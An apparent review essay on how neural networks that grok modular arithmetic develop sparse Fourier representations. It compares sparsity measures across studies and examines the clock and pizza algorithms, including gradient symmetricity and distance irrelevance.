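The winning frequency in the race depends on chance, but *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a case where the data determine it. A fixed list of p values, the template, represents 0, and the same list shifted by a places represents a. A two-layer network with a square nonlinearity takes the shifted lists for a and b and has to produce the list shifted by a + b.

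The theory divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero, and active ones. Dormant neurons turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error, until one of them becomes active. The active neurons then adjust to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats. For modular addition, the theory predicts that the network learns the template's frequencies in steps, from strongest to weakest.

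The experiment used p = 20 and a template of three cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. Training proceeded in steps, as predicted, and the neurons formed groups whose members shared a frequency but had different phases.

In such a network, the number of key frequencies grows from one to two to three during training, and the IPR of the whole layer should fall as each new frequency joins. In the transformers above, the IPR of the embedding rises as frequencies drop out. A rising IPR is therefore not a general sign of learning. The direction of change depends on whether the network starts with large random weights that training has to remove, or with tiny ones that let frequencies appear one after another.

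The prediction is of little use for determining the order in ordinary modular addition, because a one-hot vector has equal power at every frequency and so gives none of them an advantage. This is consistent with the learned frequencies varying between seeds, and even between two runs with the same seed.

### Deriving the waves from the data

Both theories above work with waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives them from the training data, using how often each pair of b and the answer c occurs for a given a. If a is 3, c is always b + 3, so the table of b against c has a single diagonal line, shifted by three places. Each value of a gives a different shift.

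With small starting weights, these shifts control the main part of the gradient. The order of two shifts makes no difference to the result, and for this reason all of them have the same basic patterns, which a shift only multiplies by a constant. Those patterns are the Fourier waves. In terms of them, the equations for training separate by frequency:

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}\approx C\,w_k\,\overline{v_k}-\lambda u_k$$

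Here u, v and w are a neuron's Fourier coefficients for the first input, the second input and the output, the bar denotes complex conjugation, λ is the weight decay, and C is a constant. The equations for v and w have nearly the same form. These equations again describe a race, now with separate weights for the two inputs, and the winner's output phase approaches the sum of its input phases.

The derivation also shows which nonlinearities can work. Given a alone, every value of c is equally likely, so the linear part of the nonlinearity contributes nothing useful at this stage. The first useful contribution comes from its square term. In the experiments, a linear network and one with tanh, which has no square term, generalized badly or not at all, while a square nonlinearity and ReLU worked well. The derivation does not cover ReLU because of its kink at zero, but ReLU does have an even part.

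Weight decay acts as a threshold. Without it, each frequency would diverge at a finite time that depends on its starting weights. With it, the frequencies compete in a rescaled time that slows exponentially and never passes C/λ. A frequency that would diverge only after C/λ shrinks away instead. If this is true of all of a neuron's frequencies, the whole neuron fades.

The paper tested this on a network with p = 113, 2,000 neurons and the nonlinearity GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). The network was trained with Adam on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. The paper measured sparsity as the share of each neuron's strongest frequency and compared it with the size of the neuron's weights at epochs 10, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Most neurons shrank towards zero. A few grew as accuracy improved, and these had high sparsity.

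An IPR averaged over neurons without regard to their size can therefore be low even when nearly all the layer's power is in pure waves. Suppose a tenth of the neurons become perfect waves and the rest fade without changing the shape of their random weights. The mean IPR, with sine and cosine power added at each frequency, is then only 0.13. Weighting each neuron by its power would give a value close to 1.

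A smaller test compared the simplified equations with real training for p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a main frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these, compared with the one third expected from guessing among the three possible frequencies. The paper limits its claim to the early regime in which the simplified gradient dominates. This excludes the late cleanup, where much of the rise in sparsity takes place.

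### Sparsity at the end of training in three architectures

Manir and Rupa compared a transformer with two MLPs, all trained on the same 20% of the addition table for p = 97. The MLPs add the two learned embeddings and pass the sum through several hidden layers. The results table lists each embedding's top-five share, the frequencies involved, and the delay before the network generalized.

| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Their share | Delay before generalizing |
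|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% | 12,000 steps |
| MLP with GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% | 26,000 steps |
| MLP with ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% | 80,000 steps |

The ReLU network took three times as long to generalize as the GELU network but ended up just as sparse, so a network's final sparsity indicates little about how long it took to generalize.

Attention itself may promote sparsity, as Manir and Rupa suggest, but their comparison can't establish this because the networks also differed in other ways. The transformer used AdamW and the MLPs used plain gradient descent with momentum, each with its own weight decay, and the MLPs had more layers. Each network was also trained with only one seed, although the number of frequencies can vary between reruns. A better test would compare the transformer with an otherwise identical one whose attention is held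 constant.

The root mean square of the weights was tracked during training. At the moment of generalization, it was about 0.022 in five networks of equal width, including both transformers and MLPs, with a spread of about 15%. The Fourier spectrum was not tracked in this way, so it is unknown whether the transformer was already sparser before it generalized.

### Do the curves show a jump?

The next table sorts the networks trained on numbers as plain symbols by how they combine their two inputs.

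| Inputs combined by | Study | p | Share of table | Optimizer | Measure | Curve | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 30% | AdamW | Gini, embedding and output | slow rise, then a sharp one during cleanup | 5 key frequencies |
| Attention | 575-lab | 113 | 30% | AdamW | share of each frequency | long rise, somewhat faster after the transition | 92% in 4 frequencies |
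| Attention | Lin | 29 | 50% | AdamW | kernel's match with waves in a + b | fastest near the start of grokking | 2 key frequencies |
| Attention | Manir and Rupa | 97 | 20% | AdamW | top-five share | end only | 98.5% |
| Sum | He and colleagues | 23 | 75% | AdamW | mean IPR per neuron | rises during memorization, then two stages of pruning | nearly one frequency per neuron |
| Sum | Manir and Rupa | 97 | 20% | gradient descent with momentum | top-five share | end only | 75% and 76% |
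| Concatenation | Gromov | 97 | about half in the main runs | AdamW | mean IPR per neuron | slow rise, faster from grokking on, then level | below the hand-built solution |
| Concatenation | Lin | 29 | 70% | AdamW | kernel's match with waves in a + b | smooth, fastest near the start of grokking | 26.5 out of 28 |
| Concatenation | *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | 113 | 80% | Adam | share of strongest frequency per neuron | four snapshots | a few large, sparse neurons |

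None of these curves looks like a jump. The sharpest is the Gini coefficient of Nanda and colleagues, but even its cleanup phase lasts 4,600 epochs, about half as long as the training before it. All the curves change pace near the transition. They would support using sparsity as a progress measure that grows along with the solution more than they would support a sharp boundary between two phases. A gradual curve in one run doesn't rule out such a boundary, though, because testing for one means comparing finished networks across different amounts of data or values of p.

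None of these studies tracked sparsity in clock-like and pizza-like networks under one protocol, but their designs and logits allow rough labels. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has clock-like logits, since the clock formula explains 95% of their variation. Gromov's network does too, because its trained phases are close to random. In the network of He and colleagues, shared weights force every phase gap to zero, as in the pizza. The mean IPR rises before and after generalization in both Gromov's network and that of He and colleagues, so the gradual rise doesn't seem specific to one algorithm.

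The two curves can't safely be compared in more detail, because the networks also differ in p, nonlinearity, training data and weight decay. Isolating the algorithm's effect would require changing only how the inputs combine, and recording both the phase gap and the sparsity at every checkpoint.

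## Experiments that change the task, the labels or the sparsity itself

Sparsity rises along with generalization during training, but many other things change at the same time, so experiments that deliberately change one condition are a better test of sparsity as an order parameter. A good order parameter should respond when the change affects whether the network generalizes, and should otherwise stay the same.

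### Networks that learn without a delay

Manning-Coe and colleagues multiplied the random starting weights of a ReLU network by different constants. The network had 512 hidden neurons and was trained on 70% of the addition table for p = 113. With a multiplier above about 0.4, it grokked, meaning that the delay before it generalized was longer than the time it took to fit the training pairs. With a smaller multiplier, it learned steadily. All the networks reached 100% accuracy.

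The mean IPRs mentioned earlier are similar with grokking (0.43) and without it (0.53), so sparsity in a trained network is not evidence that its accuracy jumped during training. This is acceptable for an order parameter, which should describe a system's state rather than its history.

In the same experiments, networks trained with small starting weights and batches of 64 examples became easier to prune (more of their weights could be set to zero without much loss of accuracy), but their mean IPR fell. With ten times the weight decay, the mean IPR fell almost tenfold, even though the network lost only 5% of its accuracy when Manning-Coe and colleagues removed 95% of its weights. The drop in IPR disappeared with batches of 200.

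They interpret the low IPR as a breakdown of the Fourier representation. The IPR could also be low because most neurons had faded, as in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, and an unweighted mean still counted them. In that case, pruning could remove most of the layer without harm. Weighting each neuron by its power would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Wrong labels and two kinds of neurons

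Doshi and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with a square nonlinearity on half the addition table for p = 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. A network can learn those random labels only by memorizing them. Without regularization, the network memorized them and still got nearly every test pair right.

The neurons' IPRs had two peaks, which suggests that some neurons store the wrong labels while others add. Doshi and colleagues tested this by removing neurons one at a time:

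- When they started with the lowest IPR, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell steadily, while test accuracy stayed high. Overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of labels that were correct.
- When they started with the highest IPR, test accuracy fell, while the network still reproduced the corrupted labels.

This is good evidence that a neuron's IPR reflects its role. The mean IPR across neurons is much less informative. If half the neurons are pure waves and half are random, removing the random half nearly doubles the mean without improving test accuracy, which was already near 100%.

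Regularization changed how many of the wrong labels the network learned. Test accuracy was close to 100% in all of these cases:

| Regularization | Corrupted labels memorized | IPRs of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | nearly all | two peaks |
| Moderate weight decay | some | shifted upwards |
| Strong weight decay | none | almost all high |
| Batch normalization | none | low-IPR neurons remain |

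Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor. Doshi and colleagues tested it in a network trained on 65% of the table with 20% of the labels corrupted. The IPRs were distributed much as in a network without batch normalization, but the learned factors were small for low-IPR neurons and large for high-IPR ones. The small factors reduced the output of the memorizing neurons without changing the shape of their weights, and the IPR measures only that shape.

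### Multiplication and the ordinary spectrum

Changing the task causes a bigger problem. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. They introduced two measures, based on the strengths μ_k and ν_k of the cosine and sine parts of the embedding at each of the n frequencies:

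$$\text{FFD}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf 1\{\mu_k>\tfrac12\max_j\mu_j\}+\mathbf 1\{\nu_k>\tfrac12\max_j\nu_j\}\Big)$$

$$\text{FCR}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\min\Big(\frac{\mu_k}{\nu_k},\frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\Big)$$

Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind. It is near 1 for a random embedding with many dimensions and about 0.1 for an embedding that uses five of 48 frequencies equally. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) is near 1 when cosines and sines are balanced and near 0 when one kind dominates.

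As transformers learned addition, the density fell and the ratio stayed high. With multiplication, the density stayed at 1.0 and the ratio fell. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies, mostly as cosines. On this evidence alone, sparsity would be an order parameter for addition but not for multiplication.

### Listing the residues in a different order

Multiplication becomes addition if one writes the nonzero residues as powers of a suitable number g, called a primitive root. Each residue's exponent is its discrete logarithm. For p = 7 one can take g = 3, whose powers from 3^0 to 3^5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 modulo 7. Multiplying 5 by 4 then means adding their logarithms, 5 and 4, modulo 6, which gives 3. The residue with logarithm 3 is 6, the remainder of 20 divided by 7.

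Now suppose that an embedding places each residue on a circle, at an angle of 60° times its logarithm. The two coordinates are simple waves in logarithmic order but look irregular in ordinary order:

| Residue a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| First coordinate | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

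With a zero added for residue 0, the ordinary Fourier transform divides their power as follows:

| Ordinary frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| Second coordinate | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Both together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For any odd prime, such a circle has a single frequency in logarithmic order and a perfectly flat spectrum in ordinary order. A Fourier measure that uses the ordinary order therefore cannot distinguish an embedding made of these circles from a random high-dimensional one.

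This calculation may also explain the cosines. Going from a to −a adds (p−1)/2 to the logarithm, which shifts a wave of frequency k by k half turns. The wave therefore has the same value at a and −a if k is even and opposite values if k is odd, so its ordinary spectrum contains only cosines in the first case and only sines in the second. A falling ratio would then mean most of the power is at even logarithmic frequencies. Some must remain at odd ones, because the network has to distinguish a from −a. The residue 0, which has no logarithm, may also contribute, since any weight specific to it adds only cosines.

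Furuta and colleagues found a similar pattern for sums of powers, aⁿ + bⁿ, where the ratio fell further for even n. An even power is the same for a and −a, so the network can solve the task with cosines alone.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, tested the change of order on a transformer that had grokked multiplication modulo 113, with zero left out:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
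|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Participation ratio | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen labels the second row the inverse participation ratio, but values above 1 only make sense as an effective number of frequencies. Nguyen calculates the Gini coefficient from norms, which give weak frequencies more weight than power would, so a value of 0.58 is consistent with a network that has four key frequencies out of 56. If each of the other 52 has 4% of a key frequency's norm, the Gini coefficient is about 0.58 and the participation ratio about 4.2, although the four key frequencies hold 98% of the power.

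Nguyen found the same structure, with four to seven key frequencies, for ten primes from 59 to 113. At p = 113, it appeared in about 80% of random seeds. The same structure is expected because multiplying the nonzero residues modulo 113 is addition modulo 112 with the symbols renamed.

The logarithmic order also helps explain a puzzling result from Furuta and colleagues, who froze parts of a trained transformer and reused them for another task. An embedding trained on addition hindered multiplication, but attention and neurons trained on addition sped it up when the network could learn a new embedding and output matrix. A part that adds angles should work for both tasks, as long as the embedding places the residues on the circle in the right order for each.

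In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 60 transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113 and measured during training how far their hidden neurons agreed on a strongest frequency under logarithmic, ordinary and random orders. Agreement reached a fixed threshold first in logarithmic order in all 60 networks. Because agreement was already higher in that order before training, Sivasankar also compared when it had risen by the same amount from each starting level. Logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each prime.

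A claim about when structure forms therefore depends on the chosen order, unless the measure doesn't use one. Even in the right order, the timing poorly predicted when a network would grok, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Sivasankar also withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper that this agreement between neurons causes grokking, because the experiment behind it had never manipulated the agreement.

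### A recurrent network

Sparse spectra also appear in a recurrent network, which has neither attention nor separate weights for the two inputs. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one that reads a, b and the equals sign in turn, updating a hidden state of 256 numbers each time. When trained on 30% of the addition table for p = 113, the network used the same six frequencies in its embedding, hidden states and output matrix. Other runs, trained on up to 70% of the table, used six to eight frequencies.

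The network seems to use a clock-like algorithm. For each frequency, Rangamani fitted the relevant part of the final hidden state with a sine and a cosine of ω(a + b), with relative errors of at most 1.7%. The pizza algorithm's output has a factor that depends on a − b, which would have made the errors much larger.

The recurrent network succeeds with tanh, although a feedforward network with tanh generalized poorly in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. The Taylor expansion of tanh has no square term around zero but has one around any other point, so an offset in the hidden state could supply the missing products.

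Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output matrix one by one. This makes the spectrum sparser, and the table gives the IPR that the remaining frequencies would have if they were equally strong:

| Frequencies left | IPR if equally strong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.3% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 28.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 6.2% |

With a single frequency at p = 113, the correct answer scores so little above the next-best one that slight errors in the hidden state can put a wrong answer first. The sparsest spectrum here has the worst accuracy, so a high IPR in an output matrix is not sufficient for generalization.

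### Training with a penalty on Fourier coefficients

Researchers can also make the weights sparse during training to see whether the network generalizes sooner. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani added an ℓ₁ penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and output matrices. Their networks trained up to three times faster and had no grokking delay.

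Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squares, which does not depend on how a given amount of power is divided among frequencies. The ℓ₁ penalty uses the sum of absolute values, so it favors putting the same power into fewer frequencies. For example, one coefficient of 1 and four coefficients of 0.5 have the same sum of squares, but the sum of absolute values is 1 for the single coefficient and 2 for the four.

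The speedup from penalizing the Fourier coefficients directly is better causal evidence than a training curve. It suggests that part of the usual delay is the time a network needs to concentrate its power on a few Fourier components. But the penalty also shrinks the weights and favors the right basis from the start, so the speedup can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

Changes that contain no information about waves can also speed up grokking. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) amplified the slowly changing part of the gradient, which cut the median time to generalization by 23% compared with the same seeds without amplification. Howe's largest speedups, with a median of 8.6 times, came from limiting the total size of the weights. An ℓ₁ penalty doesn't always remove the delay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*,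 Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found that a small ℓ₁ penalty can itself produce grokking when a sparse solution exists.

Howe's main experiment comes closer to testing whether the content of such a penalty matters. An extra term in the loss pulled together the hidden representations of certain pairs (a, b) and pushed the others apart. Only the rule for grouping the pairs changed. The transformers had 50,000 epochs to learn addition modulo 97:

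| Grouping | Runs that generalized | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | none |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it requires the same waves in a and b as addition does. Networks trained with this grouping still generalized, though no faster, while random groups prevented generalization. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), grouped pairs by magnitude, a learnable rule that requires different features, and only 1 of 15 runs generalized. Both the waves a penalty encourages and how the network combines them therefore seem to matter.

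The title's claim of causal control is still too strong for the correct grouping. That grouping produced the fastest run, but eight of its 30 runs failed to generalize in time, while every run without the extra term succeeded. Howe attributes the failures to a side effect, weight growth. The grouping also acts on hidden representations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a sparse embedding.

A sparse embedding isn't necessary for generalization. Furuta and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, which were not sparse, and the transformers still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. The transformers' later layers may have developed sparse Fourier components.

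A sparse embedding is not sufficient for high accuracy either. The project page *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold* describes a one-layer network that had to learn both addition and multiplication, with a penalty that favored waves in both orders. The embedding reached a Fourier concentration of about 77% in each order, but accuracy was only 26% for addition and 16% for multiplication because the rest of the network had not learned to use the waves.

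Sparsity is also harder to measure when a network learns both addition and multiplication. Dalal and colleagues found that these two tasks mix their Fourier spectra in the same embedding dimensions, whereas addition and subtraction share one spectrum. Suppose that, for p = 113, half the power is in five equal waves for addition and half is in circles for multiplication. With the numbers in ordinary order, the multiplication half looks like a flat background, and the participation ratio is about 16 instead of the 5 expected from addition alone. Dalal and colleagues separated the two spectra by applying their penalty to groups of embedding dimensions.

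One could test how much of the threefold speedup comes from sparsity itself by applying the same penalty after shuffling the order of the residues. The network would be under equal pressure to be sparse, but in a basis that doesn't suit addition.

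## Comparing trained networks across the clock and pizza boundary

In theory, changing only the phases of a network's waves can turn a clock into a pizza. The two largest comparisons of trained networks, both on addition modulo 59, disagree about whether the networks actually fall into these two groups. Zhong and colleagues found a boundary between the groups when they varied the attention rate, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found almost no difference between networks from the two ends of that range.

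### Varying the attention rate

The transformers of Zhong and colleagues read a and b, without an equals sign, and give the answer at the position of b. Each of four attention heads, which work in parallel, assigns one weight to a and one to b, and the two weights add up to 1. The attention rate α mixes the matrix M of these weights with a matrix J of ones:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

For example, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.55 when α is 0.5. When α is 0, both weights are 1 for every pair of inputs, so attention only adds and any multiplication has to come from the neurons.

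In one set of experiments, the embeddings had 128 dimensions and each run had a random attention rate between 0 and 1. In another, the embedding width also varied, from 32 to 512. The hidden layer was four times as wide as the embedding, so these networks had between 128 and 2,048 hidden neurons. Each run trained for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the table, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2. Zhong and colleagues discarded the few runs that ended below 100% validation accuracy, so the remaining networks can't be distinguished by accuracy.

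Model A, the example of a pizza, is the constant-attention transformer whose logits fit the pizza formula much better than the clock formula. The example of a clock was Model B, which has ordinary attention. Comparing hundreds of networks required measures that a program could compute without anyone looking at plots.

### Gradient symmetricity

The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding shows how the logit would respond to a small change in each of the embedding's dimensions. Gradient symmetricity compares this response for the two inputs. If $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for answer c, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two embeddings, it is

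$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and S is a random set of 100 triples.

A pizza's logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are equal and the measure is 100%. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A's small shortfall probably comes from a residual connection that passes the embedding of b around the attention step, so the network processes the two inputs slightly differently.

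The phase-gap calculation gives these percentages a more exact meaning, although Zhong and colleagues did not make this connection. Treat the points for a and b on one circle as complex numbers x and y. With a squared activation and symmetric phase gaps, the logit for c is proportional to the real part of

$$e^{-i\omega c}\left(2xy + r x^2 + r y^2\right)$$

where r is again the average cosine of the phase gap. Differentiating with respect to x and y gives gradients whose cosine similarity is

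$$\frac{2r+(1+r^2)\cos\Delta}{1+r^2+2r\cos\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\omega(a-b)$$

Averaged over all pairs, this is r. On one circle, gradient symmetricity therefore measures the phase gap, and is 1 for a pizza and 0 for a perfect clock. With several equally strong circles, the average rises to between r and 2r/(1 + r²), but the end points stay the same.

By this standard, Model B isn't a perfect clock. If the calculation applied to it directly, its r would be between 0.17 and 0.33. But a transformer with learned attention is more complicated than the network in the calculation, because its attention weights also change when an embedding changes.

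### Distance irrelevance

The other measure uses only the logit of the right answer, $L_{a,b}=Q_{ab,\,a+b}$. It asks how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference d, compared with how much it varies overall:

$$q = \frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\left(L_{i,\,i+d}\right)}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\left(L_{i,j}\right)}$$

When the logit depends only on the difference, the numerator and q are both zero, while q is close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant. Model A had a q of 0.17 and Model B had a q of 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

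The difference between the inputs, a − b, explains at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B, the clock example. So even the clock's correct logits may depend partly on a − b.

The measure q is undefined for a perfect clock. The right answer's logit is the same for every pair, as in the largest-margin network of Morwani and colleagues, so both standard deviations are zero. In a nearly perfect clock, q therefore measures the kind of imperfection that remains.

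Suppose the correct logit averages 100, and the part of its variation that depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b, has a standard deviation of 1, while the rest has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then q is about 0.1, well inside the range for pizzas, although the logit varies by only about 1%. Independent random logits score about 0.99. A high q therefore shows that the correct logit varies little with a − b compared with its other variation, but not that the network adds angles.

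| Network | r | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pizza, one circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal network halfway between, one circle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideal clock, one circle | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Model A | | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Model B | | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The middle row also shows that, without noise, q is zero for any r above zero, so it can't be used to measure how far a network is from either algorithm.

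When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the sign of a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity near 1, but a network with gradient symmetricity near 1 need not have low distance irrelevance. Yip and colleagues' main example is a network with constant attention, which makes its gradients nearly symmetric whatever it learns, yet the clock formula explains 98% of the variation in its logits.

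### The boundary and how it moves

At low attention rates, most of the circular networks that Zhong and colleagues trained were pizzas by these measures, and at high rates most were clocks. The boundary between the two regions rises with width and is almost a straight line in their plot of attention rate against width.

Wider networks need a higher attention rate before multiplying with attention becomes the easier solution. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes this to the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. Each attention weight is a single number regardless of the network's width, while a linear layer's output is a vector that gets longer as the network widens, so the linear layers gain more from added width. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately from width.

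The change also appeared with GELU in place of ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input. Extending the boundary to larger widths suggests that very wide networks could be pizzas even with ordinary attention. After several attempts with a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1, Zhong and colleagues got a pizza with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, so ordinary attention doesn't always produce a clock.

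A network can also cross the boundary between clock and pizza during training. In a run with an attention rate of 1, an early pizza-like pattern gradually disappeared. The label "clock" or "pizza" therefore describes a trained network at a particular time, not its architecture.

It is still unclear how abrupt the boundary is. Zhong and colleagues describe the transitions as both sharp and continuous, and they suggest that some networks in between use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. They sorted networks by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then drew the boundary by logistic regression, which finds a line whether the underlying change is abrupt or gradual.

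### Networks without attention

Zhong and colleagues also trained several networks without attention, with 256-dimensional embeddings and hidden layers. These networks are useful because they combine the inputs differently and avoid the complications of attention.

| How the inputs combine | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added embeddings | 1 | less pizza-like than with an extra layer |
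| Added embeddings | 2 | lower distance irrelevance, more circular |
| Same linear layer applied to each, then added | 2 | similar to the row above |
| Added, with a separate embedding for each input | 1 | roughly the same as the first row |
| Concatenated embeddings | 1 | very high distance irrelevance, more often non-circular |

The last two rows are the most interesting. Separate embeddings could place a and b in different planes, which would let the phase gap vary from neuron to neuron. The results hardly changed, so training apparently makes little use of this freedom. Concatenation has a large effect, and phase gaps spread around the whole circle would produce the high distance irrelevance seen there.

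Zhong and colleagues found that the logits of one such concatenated network were similar to a clock's but not identical, and they left the difference for later work. Their results therefore already included a division between networks that was unrelated to attention.

### Circularity is a measure of sparsity

The main plots of the boundary include only networks with a circularity of at least 99.5%, which excludes most of the trained networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, 34.31% met this threshold. The figures for two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%.

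Circularity starts from the principal components of the embedding, the independent directions in which it varies most. The l-th component gives each residue j a value $v_{l,j}$, so it is a list of p numbers with a Fourier spectrum of its own. Circularity averages the strongest frequency's share over the first four components:

$$c=\frac14\sum_{l=1}^{4}\max_k\left(\frac{2}{p\sum_j v_{l,j}^2}\left|\sum_j v_{l,j}\,e^{2\pi i jk/p}\right|^2\right)$$

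The factor of 2 accounts for the equal peaks of a real wave at k and p − k. For a component with zero mean, the expression in large brackets equals the share $s_k$ defined earlier, with sine and cosine power added. So circularity is a top-one share, similar to the top-five share of Manir and Rupa. Four pure waves give a circularity of 1, and random components modulo 59 give about 0.14.

It also tightly bounds the IPR. For any spectrum, the IPR is at least the square of the largest share and at most the largest share. A network with a circularity of 99.5% therefore has a mean IPR of at least 0.99 over these four components. Every network in the main plots has a mean IPR between 0.99 and 1, while their gradient symmetricity ranges from low values typical of clocks to nearly 1.

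The plots clearly illustrate that clocks and pizzas can be equally sparse, but the selection makes this result inevitable. They can't show whether sparsity would otherwise have changed across the boundary, because they exclude networks that are less sparse in these components. Zhong and colleagues observed non-circular networks at low attention rates, which suggests that the share of networks passing the filter may depend on the attention rate.

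Filtering by circularity is less of a concern because the transition still appeared in the experiments with separate embeddings or an equals sign, where Zhong and colleagues did not filter. Their unfiltered plots for the main experiments are noisier, but they do not report that the pattern disappears.

The filter also doesn't fully constrain sparsity, because it sets no upper limit on the number of circles. It tests the purity of only four components, which is enough for two circles, so a network with two frequencies and a network with six can both have a circularity of 1. If the frequencies in each network are equally strong, the networks' embeddings have participation ratios of 2 and 6, respectively.

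### Non-circular doesn't have to mean non-sparse

A network can fail the filter even if its embedding uses very few frequencies. Suppose the embedding has two circles of exactly equal strength, with frequencies 17 and 3. Principal component analysis ranks directions by strength, so it has no reason to prefer a direction with one frequency over a mixture of both. A component that mixes them equally is

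$$v_j=\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot17j}{59}+\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot3j}{59}$$

and each frequency has half its power. The component scores 0.5. If the analysis picks its four directions at random within the space of the two circles, the average score is 0.75, far below the threshold. Yet the combined spectrum of the embedding still has just two frequencies, and rotating the components back would recover two perfect circles.

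The same threshold excludes waves that aren't quite cosines. A triangle wave has about 98.6% of its power at its main frequency, so four triangle waves would fail. Zhong and colleagues show one non-circular network whose first component looks like a straight line after they rearrange the residues. If such a line climbs steadily, then jumps back to its start, it is a sawtooth wave, with about 61% of its power at one frequency and an IPR of 0.40. The sawtooth is much sparser than a random list, although it is not a circle.

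*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a simpler explanation of the non-circular plots. It computed the Fourier spectrum of each component in a network trained on addition modulo 91. The first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle when plotted against each other, while the first and third had different frequencies, 35 and 8, and formed a looping Lissajous curve. According to the paper, this answers the open questions about non-circular embeddings.

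It explains how circular embeddings can produce odd-looking plots, but not the low circularity scores, because circularity is measured for each component separately. Two components with pure frequencies of 35 and 8 each score 1, whatever shape they make together. The runs that failed the filter must have had components with mixed or distorted waves. It is unknown how many of those runs were still sparse overall, but the combined spectrum of the embedding would have shown this.

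### The case for one algorithm

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar data learn similar internal solutions. If this is true, understanding one network helps us understand others. The clock and the pizza became a well-known counterexample because they appear to be different solutions to the same small task.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* tries to remove the counterexample by looking at individual neurons. Its basic unit is the simple neuron, whose input before the nonlinearity is one wave in a plus one wave in b, both of the same frequency:

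$$N(a,b)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{p}+\phi_L\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{p}+\phi_R\right)$$

To compare neurons of different frequencies, the paper reorders the residues by their position on the circle, so that every neuron has a frequency of 1. Neurons from an MLP, Model A and Model B then all look like the same kind of wave.

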